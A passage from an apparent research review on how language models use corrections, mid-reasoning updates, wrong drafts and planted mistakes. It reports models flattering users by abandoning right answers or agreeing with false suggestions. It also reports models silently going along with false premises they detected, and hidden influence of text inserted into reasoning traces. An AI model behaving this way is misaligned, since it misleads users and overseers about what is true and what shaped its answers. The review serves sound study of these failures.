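The Qwen models lost much of their gain, but the two OpenAI models lost almost none. The list would have been only about 25,000 tokens long even if a model had lacked every fact for all 500 Wikipedia questions. The smaller models probably failed to find or select the right facts, rather than rejecting them.

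Longer reasoning did not help Qwen-3 8B with this. In thinking mode, its score fell from 73.6% when it was given facts for one question to 11.2% when it was given facts for 500. A model has a much easier task when a user supplies one relevant fact in a conversation, but it may have the same problem when a user pastes in a long document of updates.

### Unused facts and faulty reasoning

A low Holistic Pass score can mean that the model did not use a fact or that it used all the facts and still went wrong. To distinguish these cases, Feng and colleagues tracked each fact through the answer. Depending on the kind of question, an average of 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts across the models were the first in their chain that the reasoning failed to support. Another 7.6% to 32.2% were also unsupported but came after such a failure.

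Feng and colleagues interpret the second set of figures as a cascade, in which one mistake leads to later ones. This is plausible for a chain of facts, since a model that starts with Sunak would not normally go on to mention Starmer's wife. But the analysis counts every later omission as part of a cascade, whatever its cause, so a model that omitted two steps for unrelated reasons would get the same result.

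Faulty reasoning despite having the right facts was most common in programming. When given the missing facts, o4-mini used all the required functions correctly in 77.0% of its programs, but only about half of those programs (40.6% of the total) also solved the task. This is not surprising, because knowing how to call a function is a small part of writing a program. The 40.6% figure is less certain than a normal programming score because the researchers had trouble with the test software, so they had GPT-5 mini judge whether each program would pass instead of running it.

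The score for reasoning can also miss facts that a model used. When Qwen-3 1.7B reasoned at length before answering, it answered 75.6% of mathematics problems correctly, up from 57.6%, but its Full Knowledge Entailment fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. Since it solved more problems, it was probably using facts that it did not restate in the steps the judge read. The paper concludes that longer thinking harmed the Qwen models, which is true of the combined score but not always of the accuracy of their answers.

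In all these tests, the new facts came with the question, before the model had given any answer, so applying the results to corrections in later turns is an inference. A later correction could be harder to use because the model's wrong answer is still in its input, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model changed its answer less often when it could see that answer. A later correction could also be easier to use, because it often directs the model to the one fact that matters.

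### False formulas in the question

TRACK supplies only true facts. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as TRACK, tests the opposite case, in which the user supplies false information and the model already has the correct information.

In one example, a canal has a cross-section of 550 square metres and is 14 metres wide at the top and 8 metres at the bottom. The user asks for its depth and suggests that the area equals the difference between the two widths multiplied by the depth. This formula gives a depth of about 92 metres. The correct formula uses the average of the widths, 11 metres, and gives 50 metres.

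The researchers added false formulas like this to 400 mathematics questions. To make sure each model had the necessary knowledge, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly in an earlier run without the formula. In another version, they also warned the model in the prompt that the user could be wrong and told it to point out and correct any errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

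| Model | No formula | False formula | False formula and instruction to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.2 | 33.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3 235B (thinking) | 98.2 | 84.6 | 93.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly 33.6% of the time with no instruction about errors, and 33.5% of the time when the researchers told it to follow whatever the user supplied. It had apparently treated the false formula as part of the request. When the researchers invited it to correct mistakes, it recovered most of its accuracy, so its errors came more from how it interpreted the request than from an inability to recognise the false formula.

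The instruction was much less effective for other models. In a closer analysis of the replies, models told to correct errors replaced the false formula with a right one in only 48.25% of cases, made a wrong correction in 34.75%, and did not try in 17%. The instruction made Llama 3.2 1B attempt corrections far more often, but nearly all the additional corrections were wrong, so its accuracy fell.

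The researchers also inserted an accurate correction at different points in the written reasoning of three small Llama models. It helped most when it came in the first tenth of the steps. In the 1B model, a correction that came after several steps of work from the false formula could leave the answers worse than no correction.

Feng, Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrected an error. Its accuracy on questions with false formulas rose from 85.6% to 95.1%, or to 95.7% with an added instruction in the prompt to correct errors. Its accuracy on questions without false formulas fell from 98.0% to 95.7%, so the fine-tuned model did about equally well on both kinds of question. Gains on questions with false formulas were smaller for a Llama model (from 38% to 44%) and a small reasoning model (from 71% to 76%).

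After this training, GPT-4o mini attempted a correction every time it saw a false formula. About a fifth of those corrections were inaccurate, although the final answer was usually right. Every training example contained an error to correct, and the comparison questions contained no user formula. The results therefore do not show whether the model would leave a correct formula alone, since a model that objected to every user formula could score just as well.

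### Updates partway through the reasoning

Reasoning models can work on a problem for minutes, and users may notice a mistake in their request while they wait. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when new information arrives before the model has finished. They altered mathematics and programming problems, then restored the original conditions in an update, so the correct final answer was that of the original problem.

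In one example, two sides of a triangle are each 10 units long, the third is a prime number, and the model has to find the smallest possible perimeter. The answer is 22, since the third side can be 2. The update changes the equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and changes the goal to finding the largest perimeter. The third side can now be at most 15, so the answer becomes 31. A model that changed only the length of the equal sides would answer 18.

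To choose where to insert the update, Wu and colleagues first let each model reason about the altered problem without interruption. They then cut the trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, added the update, and let the model continue. Their measure is

*A*(*X*) = Pr(*a*′ = *a*\* | *X*),

where *X* is the fraction of the trace before the update, *a*′ is the model's answer, and *a*\* is the correct answer to the updated problem. If a model used updates perfectly, this probability would be the same at every insertion point, and equal to its accuracy on the original problem.

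Accuracy generally fell as the update came later, by up to 60%. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME competition problems and programming contests, and the main models were the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small. The pattern remained when the researchers compared traces by absolute length and grouped problems of similar difficulty, so it does not depend on measuring the insertion point as a percentage.

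When the models received only the altered problems, they almost never gave the original answers, so they had not simply remembered the answers to these well-known problems. Inserting updates between paragraphs instead of mid-sentence gave similar results in Qwen3-8B, so the awkward break was not the cause either.

Late updates may be harder because the model has more to discard. By the time it is 90% of the way through its trace, it may have chosen a method, calculated several intermediate results and checked its answer, all for the wrong problem. This resembles the conversations in which Laban and Hayashi found that early answers were associated with poor final ones, except that here the model has not yet shown the user anything.

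Restarting the problem with the right information would remove this difficulty but waste the completed work. Continuing from the update usually required fewer tokens in total than starting again, especially in programming. On the programming tasks, GPT-OSS-20B with a helpful prompt never used more than 110% of the tokens of an uninterrupted attempt, and the timing of the update had little effect on the model's accuracy.

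### Doubts about whether the update is valid

In many failures, the model noticed the update but questioned whether it was right, which Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. In one programming problem, a jury's scores range from 0 to a maximum, and the update raises the minimum to 1. The model repeats the update, observes that it contradicts the original statement, and goes back and forth between the two. This can happen even though the system prompt includes a warning that updates may arrive and an instruction to use them.

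The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to self-doubt, based on interruptions 30% of the way through the trace. GPT-OSS showed very little self-doubt, so the figure does not apply to every model. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the failures, and its labels matched theirs on 88% of a sample of 50.

Wu and colleagues added a short passage to the prompt after the update, written in the model's own voice. It included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and ended by introducing the revised reasoning. The passage fully solved the problem on two sets of easier mathematics questions, and a paraphrase worked about as well. On AIME and the programming tasks, the passage only narrowed the gap. Qwen3-8B remained especially unreliable in programming, and Qwen3-1.7B did poorly even on easy arithmetic.

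The success on easy problems is evidence that self-doubt is a cause, although the passage also includes an instruction to revise the reasoning, which could help by itself. On hard problems, believing the update is evidently not enough, because the model still has to work out which of its earlier results remain valid. Similarly, the models in TRACK could use every supplied fact and still write a program that did not work.

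Users of ordinary chat products cannot write in the model's reasoning trace, so the researchers also tested a setup closer to normal use. They closed the unfinished trace and sent the update as a new user message. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the special passage, but higher than when they put the update in the trace with no explanation. Some of the doubt may therefore come from the update's unusual position, since a user's words don't normally appear in the middle of a model's reasoning. The comparison is less certain because Qwen3 and Magistral often failed to format their replies correctly in this test.

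Models often act on text that researchers add to their reasoning traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints that discouraged models from including something they otherwise mentioned in more than 99% of their answers. With the hints, two Qwen models mentioned it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 26% to 44% of the time. An insertion's wording, and whether it contradicts the task, may matter as much as its position.

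Similar doubt can arise when researchers train a new fact into the model. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained on invented facts, such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. Some could answer questions based on these facts when they responded immediately, but failed when they reasoned first. In their reasoning traces, they recalled the new fact, labeled it "fictional", and returned to what they had learned before. Longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to notice the contradiction.

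A model is right to doubt that Japan's official language is Swedish, but it has no good reason to doubt a user's change to the conditions of a made-up problem. All the updates in the interruption test were valid, so a model that believed everything it was told would have had an advantage. The passage used to assure the model that an update is valid would presumably work just as well for a false one.

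The closed models that most people use do not allow this kind of interruption, because outsiders cannot edit their reasoning. Wu and colleagues approximated it with GPT-5.4 mini by turning off the model's internal reasoning and having it write its thoughts as part of the answer. The model also showed self-doubt, and the added passage helped somewhat. But it performed far below its normal level this way, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles updates in ordinary use.

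Models also follow instructions about their reasoning less well than instructions about their output. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to follow rules such as a word limit or a particular language. The models complied in 15.6% of reasoning traces and 57.3% of main responses. Even after a second message pointed out the failure, compliance in the traces stayed below 45% for every model.

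## Experiments that edit the conversation history to find the cause

A correction may fail because the model cannot solve the problem, misreads the user, or follows an earlier answer too closely. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding, removing or relabeling earlier text while keeping the question and the correction the same, then checking whether the final answer changes.

Conversation history is easy to edit because it is only text. In the memo example, a researcher would keep the request and the explanation about the postmortem but delete the board memo between them. If the next draft no longer reads like a board memo, the deleted memo was at least part of the cause. Replacing the memo with unrelated text of the same length would test whether length alone does harm, and presenting the memo as a colleague's work would test whether it matters who wrote it.

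### Wrong drafts in the prompt

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, code and puzzles. The models first attempted the problems with nothing else in the prompt, then received them again with one or two wrong solutions and an instruction to check each one before writing a new solution. The wrong solutions were actual failed attempts by the three open models that did best on the task, and the researchers used only problems that these models solved only some of the time.

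The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a draft, then with one wrong draft. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Model | AIME 2024 (10 questions) | AIME 2025 (13 questions) | HMMT 2025 (21 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 → 88.1 | 87.5 → 81.7 | 91.1 → 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 → 98.8 | 94.2 → 90.4 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 → 67.5 | 78.4 → 61.5 | 80.4 → 65.5 |
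| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 → 43.8 | 66.8 → 55.3 | 61.0 → 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 → 17.5 | 51.9 → 18.8 | 58.6 → 20.5 |

Each model answered every question 16 times. On the ten AIME 2024 questions, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was right in 83 of 160 attempts without a draft and in 28 with one. GPT-5's score barely changed on those questions but fell by about 6 points on each of the other two sets. The drafts may have been an easy test for GPT-5 because they contained weaker models' errors, which GPT-5 may rarely make itself.

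Part of GPT-OSS-20B's unusually large drop seems to come from the instruction to check the draft. When given a wrong draft without that instruction, it scored 42.3% on HMMT 2025, about twice its score with the instruction. The instruction helped some other models. Qwen3-8B scored 27.1% on GPQA, the advanced science test, with the instruction and 18.8% without it.

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers over many rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

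### Copied structure in the Game of 24

A wrong draft could lower a model's accuracy by distracting it, even if the model copies nothing from the draft. To look for copying, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player uses each of four whole numbers once to write an expression that equals 24. Such an expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

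Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the wrong draft is

(8 − 4) × (2 + 3) = 20.

One correct solution is (8 − 4) × (2 × 3) = 24. It differs from the draft in one operation, so the distance is 1. Another correct solution is 8 × ((4 + 2) − 3) = 24. Its distance is 4 because reaching it from the draft takes two deletions (the subtraction that joins 8 and 4 and the addition that joins 2 and 3) and two insertions (an addition that joins 4 and 2 and a subtraction that takes away 3). Since both solutions are correct, the distance measures how similar a solution is to the draft, not how good it is.

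Models that saw a wrong draft wrote answers closer to it than the answers they wrote without one. Some of this similarity may be harmless, since changing one operation can be the quickest way to reach 24. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on this task also fell from 78% to 42%, so it probably often kept the wrong parts.

### Drafts labelled as wrong

In these tests, the model had to work out for itself that the draft was wrong, so Cheng and colleagues ran another version in which the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect and warned against copying its answer. This is similar to a user writing "that's wrong". On most tasks, accuracy was still well below what it was without a draft (a general-knowledge test was the exception), and the Game of 24 answers still resembled the draft.

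The researchers also looked separately at the attempts in which the model itself had concluded that the draft was wrong. This selection favors successful attempts, so it should raise scores. The two Nemotron models did recover much of their accuracy, and on some tasks they did better than with no draft. However, GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on the AIME 2024 questions, compared with 51.9% with no draft. For that model at least, recognising that the draft was wrong was not enough to stop it from lowering accuracy.

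Tests of two possible remedies support this. In the first, the model revised the draft before using it. In the second, it filtered the draft by writing a general strategy without seeing it, then keeping only the draft's correct and useful steps. On GPQA, revising raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 26.7% to 33.3%, and filtering raised it to 43.7%, compared with 47.0% when there was no draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that filtering did better because the draft's errors also affect the revision but not the strategy. Both methods at least double the computation, and some of the gain may come from the extra work. With filtering, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% on HMMT 2025, compared with 80.4% when there was no draft.

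In the other trial, they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft and to reuse drafts it judged correct. When the model was given a wrong draft, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6% after training, but its scores on three other benchmarks rose by only 2 to 7 points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, which is a drawback because earlier text is often useful.

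### Mistakes that appear more than once

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong answer in one or more earlier turns and then asked the question again. On multiple-choice tests, they picked the wrong option at random, so it was not necessarily one the model was likely to choose on its own. In three small open models, one planted mistake lowered average scores by 10 to 42%, and five lowered them by 24 to 62%.

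The models were mostly copying the planted option. On GPQA, where each question has three wrong options, random errors would match the planted one a third of the time. Across seven open models, 45 to 87% of wrong answers matched it after two planted turns, and 75 to 99% did after ten. A model's performance on a question without planted mistakes only weakly predicted its performance with them, so the effect was not limited to questions the model found hard.

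Repetition also made the answers more uniform. Without planted turns, Gemma 2 9B gave varied answers to the same question, with an average entropy of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. After ten planted turns, it chose the same option in all 50 attempts, which is an entropy of 0. In the experiments with accurate feedback, researchers took low semantic entropy as a sign of confidence. Here, the planted turns produced the uniformity, so consistent answers do not show that a model was sure before the conversation began.

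The simulated users in these tests never said that an answer was wrong, so the results show how strongly uncorrected mistakes influence a model, but not how well it would respond to a correction.

Nam and colleagues reduced the effect with reinforcement learning on questions that included planted mistakes. On school science questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% before training and 91.5% afterwards. The same training without planted mistakes lowered its score to 14.4%. But the improved models did not reliably get better at correcting their own answers over several attempts.

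### Whether it matters who wrote the answer

The drafts in *Contextual Drag* came from other models and still did harm, so models do not hold on to wrong answers only because the answers are their own. Ni tested directly whether authorship matters by showing Qwen3.5-27B the same text under two different labels.

The model first answered a four-option question with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then asked the question again and either removed the model's earlier response, presented it as the model's own previous turn, or quoted it as another participant's worked solution. After that, another participant named the right option in a one-sentence note, which in some runs also included a correct argument for it. The table shows the percentage of wrong first answers that became right.

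| What the model saw before the note | No note | Note only | Note with argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 21.4 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| Its own reasoning and answer | 8.5 | 23.3 | 71.4 |
| The same text as another participant's solution | 15.7 | 44.8 | 80.0 |
| Only its own final answer | 29.6 | 43.9 | 89.7 |

Showing the model its own earlier reasoning cut repairs from 80.2% to 23.3%. Some of this drop is unrelated to the note, because the model also changed its answer less often when there was no note. After adjusting for that, Ni estimates that showing the reasoning reduced the note's effect by 40 percentage points. Showing only the final answer reduced it by 33 points, so even a short earlier answer can make a correction much less effective.

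With a true argument, the model corrected 71.4% of its wrong answers even while it could see its own reasoning. Seeing that reasoning reduced the argument's effect by only an estimated 7 points, which could be chance. The earlier reasoning often kept the model from accepting a bare assertion, but much less often from accepting a good explanation.

Some of this resistance may be reasonable. A worked solution is evidence for its answer, and a one-line note from an unknown participant is fairly weak evidence against it. By Bayes' rule, the note should count for less when the model also has a worked solution to consider. This does not justify resistance in the case of the drafts that Cheng and colleagues labelled as wrong, since the model had no reason to treat those as evidence for their answers.

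Ni's results on loyalty are clearest when the first answer was right and the note was wrong. The model gave up 27.6% of its right answers when it saw no earlier text, 1.9% when it saw its own reasoning, and 1.0% when the same reasoning appeared as someone else's. Attributing the reasoning to someone else made almost no difference, which counts against loyalty as the cause.

The evidence is weaker for wrong answers. The model corrected 44.8% of them when the reasoning appeared as someone else's, almost twice as many as when it appeared as its own. Ni's adjusted estimates are closer together, with reductions of 32 and 40 points, but both are very uncertain, so ownership could still add to the effect. Both versions also ended by asking the model whether it wanted to keep or change "your answer", which may have led it to treat the quoted solution as its own. Ni tested only this model, with its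 long reasoning mode turned off.

Nam and colleagues' results also differ by task. On geometry problems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about the same accuracy whether a wrong answer came from the user (39%) or from an earlier turn attributed to the model (37%). On controversial claims, the models reversed their usual position in 28% of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, compared with 18% when the user expressed it. Authorship may matter more for opinions than for problems with a right answer, although the user and model versions also differed in wording.

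### Leaving out the model's earlier replies

Researchers can also remove what the model wrote, instead of adding wrong text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and compared replies based on the full history with replies based on shortened versions, using GPT-5 to judge which were better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping it in full. Leaving out the earlier replies altogether lowered quality slightly. The small drop is not very surprising, because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own.

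In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", another method. The model could see its earlier code and copied a UMAP setting into the new program, which introduced a bug. It wrote a correct program when the earlier code was left out. An automated check found this kind of carry-over in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. In the most common type, the reply kept the content or style of an earlier one even though the user had asked for something else.

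Huang and colleagues then took 96 of these faulty replies, replaced the model's earlier turns with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The carry-over disappeared in every case, so the length of the history alone did not cause it. The disappearance is not very surprising, since a model can hardly carry over code or false facts that are no longer in the history. Some of the faults might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

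Omitting replies also partly restored accuracy on the arithmetic problems that Laban and Hayashi had split into pieces. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of splitting information across turns with 10,023 questions about videos. For example, a user might ask which object in a video they are thinking of, then give clues such as "It collides with something blue." The model could see the same video frames throughout. On average, 18 models scored 50.0% when they received all the clues in one list and 39.3% when they received one clue per turn.

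Deleting the model's earlier replies before its last answer raised the scores of all six models tested, by 2 to 12 points. Judging from the average scores, this closed roughly a quarter of LLaVA-Video-7B's gap between receiving the clues in separate messages and receiving them all in one, and about two thirds or more of the gap for GPT-4.1 and three other models. The rest of the gap presumably comes partly from receiving the clues in separate messages.

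Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- The replies made up only about 1% of the input in the open models, since the video frames took up nearly all of it. Removing them hardly shortened the text.
- When the user sent six empty messages and then the complete request, five of the six models scored within 3 points of their result on a single message. Having many turns was not harmful in itself.
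- When the researchers replaced the replies with ones that named a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 2 points in GPT-4.1 and by 12 to 29 points in the five open models. In a smaller test, vague reasoning that named no answer did no more measurable harm than the word "Noted."

The models relied less on the evidence in the video when their own earlier guesses were in the conversation history. The researchers tested this by hiding parts of the video. When the clues came in one message, hiding the frames that contained the evidence lowered accuracy by 15 points more than hiding the same number of other frames. In conversation, the difference was less than 6 points, and it rose to almost 14 after the researchers deleted the models' replies. All seven models tested showed this pattern, but OpenAI's o3 was among the least affected. Its difference was only 3.5 points smaller in conversation than in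 a single message.

### Answers that new evidence rules out

Suresh and colleagues also looked at turns in which a new clue ruled out an answer that had fitted all the earlier ones. The user had not objected to that answer, so the model had to detect the contradiction itself. The 14 open models repeated the refuted answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four proprietary models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, o3 and Grok 4.3) did so 15% to 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated it least often, but switched to an answer that fitted all the clues only 54% of the time.

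Models were less likely to abandon a wrong answer the more often they had given it. They changed it on the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more turns in a row. This drop fits the idea that repetition entrenches a mistake, but it is also partly due to question difficulty, because models stay wrong longest on hard questions.

In a smaller test with 100 to 150 questions per model, the user told the model that its previous answer was wrong and asked it to revise the answer using all the clues. This table compares the correction with removing the model's replies and saying nothing about the mistake.

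| Model | No correction | User says the answer is wrong | Replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.7% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 15.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% |

For the first three models, the two methods worked about equally well, even though only the correction told the model that its answer was wrong. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the correction barely helped, while removing the replies more than doubled the score. Telling the model to ignore its earlier answers did not have the same benefit as removing them. In a test of this instruction on 300 conversations, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%.

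### Evidence from inside the models

Editing the text shows only that earlier answers affect later ones. To learn how, researchers can change a model's internal states or its attention, the mechanism by which each position in the text draws on earlier positions.

After finding that a corrected day still influenced the prediction of the next word, Ding blocked attention between parts of the text to find out how. If the model simply looked back at the original "Thursday" when it was about to name the day, blocking that link should remove the influence. Blocking it removed at least half of the influence in three of nine models, including Llama 3.1 70B. In the other six, the influence remained until Ding also blocked all the text after the original statement from attending to it. Those models had already carried the old day into their representations of the later text, including the correction.

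Ding also put the word "Mistake:" before the statement in a separate text, so the model processed the statement as an error from the start. Ding then copied the model's internal states for the statement from that text into the ordinary text. The statement's influence stayed largely intact, contrary to Ding's prediction. This resembles the result that labelling a draft as wrong does not remove its effect.

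Ding's main experiment used sentences that lead the reader astray, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." At first the deer seems to be what the man hunted, but "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. After such a sentence, models were more likely to continue a new text with the structure that the sentence had just ruled out. Ding then replaced the internal states of "the deer" with states from a version in which a comma prevented the misreading. In the two largest models, this removed almost all of the effect, while replacing the states of the later words did not reduce it. The misreading therefore persisted in states that the model had computed before it processed the correcting word.

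This is direct evidence that later text can depend on states that a correction does not change. But the sentences were short and artificial, and none contained an answer that the model had worked out for itself. The route also differed between the two kinds of text and between models.

Park and colleagues blocked the models' attention to the supporting evidence and the previous answer after a user had withdrawn a premise. On one set of simple reasoning problems, blocking both lowered accuracy by almost 40 points, whether or not the right answer had changed. On a set of formal logic problems, it made little difference on average, though accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. The models needed the earlier text for some tasks, so blocking it entirely is not a general solution. The researchers call these results descriptive because the comparison runs used different software and separately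 generated histories.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies a related failure, in which a user's request contains a false claim and the model carries out the task without pointing this out. The model apparently detected the error whether or not it corrected it, because its internal representation of the claim was nearly identical in both cases. When it failed to correct the claim, its early layers attended to the claim less than when it did correct it, and its late layers attended to it about twice as much. The paper concludes that the model had already settled on complying by the time its attention returned to the error. That would explain how a model can recognise a mistake and still go along with it, but this case differs from ignoring a correction because the false claim came from the user and nobody had refuted it.

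These studies make it plausible that a model can register a correction while other parts of its computation still use the old information. None of them establishes why refuted answers still influence later responses in ordinary conversations.

### Weighing the candidate causes

Forgetting and text length explain little of the harm in these experiments. The text was usually short enough to fit easily in the context window, and neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the carry-over.

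Failure to recognise the error explains more of the harm, but not all of it. Models often did better when they could identify the mistake or had a good argument against it. But much of the harm remained even when drafts were labelled, and GPT-OSS-20B did poorly even after it had correctly rejected a draft.

The explanation that fits the widest range of results is that models tend to reuse whatever answers and methods are already in the conversation. This explains why they copied structure in the Game of 24, why they repeated random wrong options, why deleting replies helps, and why correct drafts help. None of these results requires a bias toward the model's own work, though Ni's results on wrong answers are consistent with a smaller effect from such a bias.

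Lin and colleagues proposed early commitment for ambiguous requests. It is compatible with this tendency because an early guess becomes part of the text that the model reuses. Deleting the guess helps even if the model was right to make one at the time.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is a fundamental limit of current architectures, which cannot reset their reasoning while the old text remains in the conversation. The internal evidence provides some support for this, but the size of the effect varies too much for architecture to be the only cause. Training with planted mistakes greatly changed the effect in small models, and GPT-5 and o3 showed far less of it than most open models. Developers do not publish enough about how they trained these models to show whether the difference comes from size, longer reasoning or practice at recovering from errors.

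## Experiments with mistaken corrections

A model that relied less on its earlier answers would probably accept more corrections, including mistaken ones. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, therefore limits any remedy that only makes a model more receptive. Researchers often measure sycophancy by the yield rate.

Suppose a user objects to every answer, right or wrong. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* is the correction rate and *k* is the yield rate, then accuracy changes by

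Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

as Lee (2026) points out in *Room to Reconsider*. Take a model that is right 90% of the time, corrects 60% of its wrong answers and gives up 10% of its right ones. It gains 6 points and loses 9, although its correction rate is six times its yield rate. The objections help only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is about 86% here. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose, so it needs a lower yield rate to benefit from the same objections.

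### From "are you sure?" to current models

The 2023 experiment *Are You Sure?* found that models often changed their answers, and became less accurate, when a user merely questioned them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) repeated the test with 1,000 trivia questions. Llama 3.1 70B got 73.1% right at first, but only 40.1% after the user doubted every answer without giving a reason.

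Newer models vary widely in how often they accept mistaken corrections. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) uses problems in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. In one test, a student shows the model correct work and insists that the work is wrong. Commercial models agreed with the student on 12.4% of the problems they could solve themselves. The figure was 1.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the work was the student's, the models had no earlier answer of their own in the conversation to keep.

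Challenging a model's answer can also lead it to find a mistake. Lee challenged every answer that several small open models gave to four-option questions, and varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer.

| Model and test | Longest reply (tokens) | Yield rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
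| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (school science) | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC (school science) | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies raised the correction rate much more than the yield rate, so experiments in which models must answer quickly may make objections look more harmful than they are. But the models gave their first answer as a single letter, without reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. Lee did not test whether they would have improved as much by reasoning without an objection.

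*Not One Belief* (2026) tested models on questions with short factual answers and found that doubts without a reason made them give up right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. The kind of question may explain why this differs from Lee's result, since a model can redo a calculation or compare four options but cannot work out a name it never learned.

### Conversational repair

In linguistics, repair is how people deal with trouble in a conversation, such as when one speaker signals a problem and the other rephrases or corrects something. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tests whether users can rely on repair with language models. The study gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics questions and 2,600 unsolvable ones. One unsolvable question asks how many crayons there are in 16 rows of minus 6 crayons each,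 and a good reply would point out the problem.

After each answer, the user expressed general doubt, questioned the specific answer, or suggested the number 36. The researchers chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any solvable question. The table shows the results for solvable questions, with ranges covering the three kinds of doubt.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
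|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o kept almost all its right answers, but it also repeated more than 70% of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, corrected most of its errors, but it kept only 56.6% of its right answers when the user expressed general doubt. Since 95% of its first answers were right, these rates imply that its accuracy fell to about 57%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which required a particular answer format. A model that stood by its answer without repeating it in that format would presumably have been marked wrong.

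Claude's correction rates are based on few cases. The percentages are consistent with a total of 51 wrong answers, which would make the lowest rate (11.8%) 6 corrections and the highest (23.5%) 12.

Mistral's results depended most on how the user expressed the doubt. It kept 92.2% of its right answers when the user questioned the specific answer, but only 63.8% when the user expressed general doubt. When the user suggested 36, it replaced 78.9% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones.

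On the unsolvable questions, some models gave up right responses and also kept most of their wrong ones. GPT-4o gave up 10 to 14% of its right responses and corrected only about 5 to 10% of its wrong ones. When the user suggested 36, Phi-4 gave up 22.6% of its right responses and kept at least three quarters of its wrong ones. Claude was steady on solvable questions, but on the unsolvable ones it gave the answer 36 in 1,127 cases. If a question lacks a necessary number, a model might reasonably infer that a user who proposes an answer has more information, but this does not justify agreeing that minus 96 crayons should be 36.

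### Repeated disagreement

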